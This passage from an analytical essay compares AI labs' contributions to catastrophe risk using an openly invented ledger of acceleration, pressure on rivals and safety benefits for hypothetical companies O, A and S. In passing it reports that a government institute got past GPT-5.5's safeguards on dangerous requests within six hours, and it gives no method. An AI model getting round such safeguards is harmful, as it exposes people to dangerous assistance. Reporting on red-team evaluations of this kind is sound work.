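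Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos in a simulated cyberattack, or slightly worse. OpenAI may therefore have had no lead on that skill in April. We can't extend this to general capability, because a model can be unusually good at hacking but ordinary at other things. OpenAI and Google presumably also had unreleased models.

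Anthropic's restrictions also affect the scores of models it does release. Claude Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests, so Fable 5's score there partly reflects the weaker model. Anthropic's public scores are therefore best treated as a lower limit on what it can do internally.

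### A ledger in one unit

The ledger below converts acceleration, pressure on rivals and safety benefits into percentage points of catastrophe risk, because index points don't measure how much harm a company did. The companies are again the invented O, A and S, whose marginal contributions were seven, four and one months. We assume that each month of acceleration raises the risk by half a percentage point.

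| Company | Acceleration | Pressure on rivals' safety | Safety benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| A | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| S | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The pressure column covers only rivals testing less or spending less on safety because of the company. If it also included rivals releasing models sooner, it would count some of the acceleration twice. The benefit column covers only safety work and good examples that would not have existed without the company.

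O comes out four times as harmful as A, and A is only slightly worse than S. All the inputs are made up, so the totals are not evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. The ledger is useful because people who disagree about the ranking must say which entry they would change.

### Changing the disputed entries

A critic of A might dispute three entries. The critic thinks A spurred O on more than it duplicated O's work, and puts A's acceleration at six months. The critic also thinks governments would have demanded most of A's safety practices anyway, which cuts the benefit from 1.5 points to 0.3.

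Finally, the critic adds a cost that the first ledger left out, blocked cooperation. Suppose an agreement to slow down would have lowered the risk by 15 points, and A's distrust of its rivals made the agreement 10 percentage points less likely. The expected cost is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points. A's total becomes:

6 × 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 4.7

A is now worse than O, which stays at 4.0. But it takes all three changes to get there.

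| Changes to A's entries | A's total |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Six months of acceleration | 2.0 |
| Benefit of 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Blocked cooperation | 2.5 |
| Six months and benefit of 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Six months and blocked cooperation | 3.5 |
| Benefit of 0.3 and blocked cooperation | 3.7 |
| All three | 4.7 |

Only one of the eight combinations puts A ahead of O, but that doesn't mean its probability is one in eight. People who distrust A tend to make all three changes at once. They may be right to, since a company that cares mainly about winning would probably speed up the race, exaggerate its safety work and resist agreements.

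The critic should also fill in the new column for every lab. If O reduced the chance of an agreement as much as A did, O's total rises to 5.5 and it ranks first again. A critic who counts blocked cooperation against A alone needs evidence that O would have cooperated.

The half-point per month is also a guess. If we call it h, the totals are 7h + 0.5 for O, 4h − 1.0 for A and h + 0.1 for S. O is worse than A at any positive h. At two points per month, roughly what Gan's model gives for a month of delay during the takeoff period, O scores 14.5, A scores 7.0 and S scores 2.1. The order of A and S is easier to reverse, because A is less harmful than S below about 0.37 points per month. Below 0.25, A does more good than harm.

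The order of O and A can still flip if later months matter more than early ones, as Amodei argues. Suppose O's seven months came early and cost 0.2 points each, while A's four came late and cost 1.0 each:

O: 7 × 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.9

A: 4 × 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 3.0

This one change reverses the ranking with no dispute about how much either company did.

O still scores higher than A if we divide responsibility differently. With the Shapley values of 9.5, 6.5 and 1 months, O scores 5.25, A scores 2.25 and S stays at 0.6. Even if we divide by order of arrival and assume that A came first, O scores 4.0 and A scores 3.5. In this example, a researcher would learn more by finding out when the months occurred, or whether A blocked an agreement, than by refining the method of division.

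### Harm per dollar

Now suppose O has spent $100 billion, A $80 billion and S $2 billion, and divide the first ledger by those budgets.

| Company | Total harm | Budget | Harm per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 4.0 | $100 billion | 0.040 |
| A | 1.0 | $80 billion | 0.013 |
| S | 0.6 | $2 billion | 0.300 |

S did the least harm in total, but per dollar it did 7.5 times as much harm as O and 24 times as much as A. This result again reflects the per-dollar measure's bias against small budgets.

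The bias would remain even if S added no acceleration, because its 0.1 points of pressure would still put it at 0.05 per billion, above O. To rank below O, its total harm would have to be under 0.08 points. Nobody can measure a company's effect on catastrophe risk to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the per-dollar ranking is weak evidence that S is worse than O. It does give funders a reason to look closely at a lab like S before funding it.

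### Common errors

Four errors come up often in arguments about the real companies, and each distorts the result in a fairly predictable direction.

| Error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Counting the same work for people and for their company | Total harm too high, especially for labs founded by people from older labs |
| Judging one lab by its intentions and another by its results | Too kind to the lab judged by its intentions, if the intentions were good |
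| Using hindsight | Too much blame for surprising successes, too little for risks that happened to turn out well |
| Trusting self-reported figures | Safety benefits usually too high; acceleration too high or too low |

Suppose that before leaving O, A's founders did the work behind three of the seven months credited to O. A critic who also counts those months for A raises A from 1.0 to 2.5 and the total for all three companies from 5.6 to 7.1, but this counts the same work twice. Moving the months from O to A keeps the total at 5.6 and leaves O and A at 2.5 each.

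The second error often occurs in the benefit column. If A hoped its safety practices would spread and lower the risk by 1.5 points, but only a third of that happened, its benefit is 0.5 and its total is 2.0. Someone defending A who enters the full 1.5 but judges O by what it achieved is comparing A's plans with O's record. Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat Anthropic's broken promises as proof of bad faith but OpenAI's as ordinary business.

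The ledger should include effects whether or not anyone foresaw them. Foresight matters when a critic blames a lab for harm. OpenAI didn't foresee the boom that followed ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to blame the company as if it had planned one. By the same reasoning, OpenAI deserves no credit just because its rushed launch didn't cause a disaster.

Self-reported figures are hard to avoid, because companies know far more than anyone else about their own models. Epoch AI accepts some test results from developers, who may pick the flattering ones, but it also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. A company that inflates its scores to impress customers can appear to have advanced the frontier more than it did, and so to be responsible for a larger share of the harm.

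Exaggerated safety claims work in a company's favour. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way past the model's safeguards on any dangerous request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, Transformer reported. Anyone who counts those safeguards as a benefit is therefore relying on OpenAI's word. The value assigned to them should depend on what outsiders managed to check, even if that gives a careful company too little credit.

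Companies can also understate their speed, as METR found Anthropic had done publicly. METR's estimate of the speed-up depends on Anthropic's version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, that version relies on hundreds of mostly internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. We therefore can't use METR's estimate to tell whether Anthropic sped up more than OpenAI.
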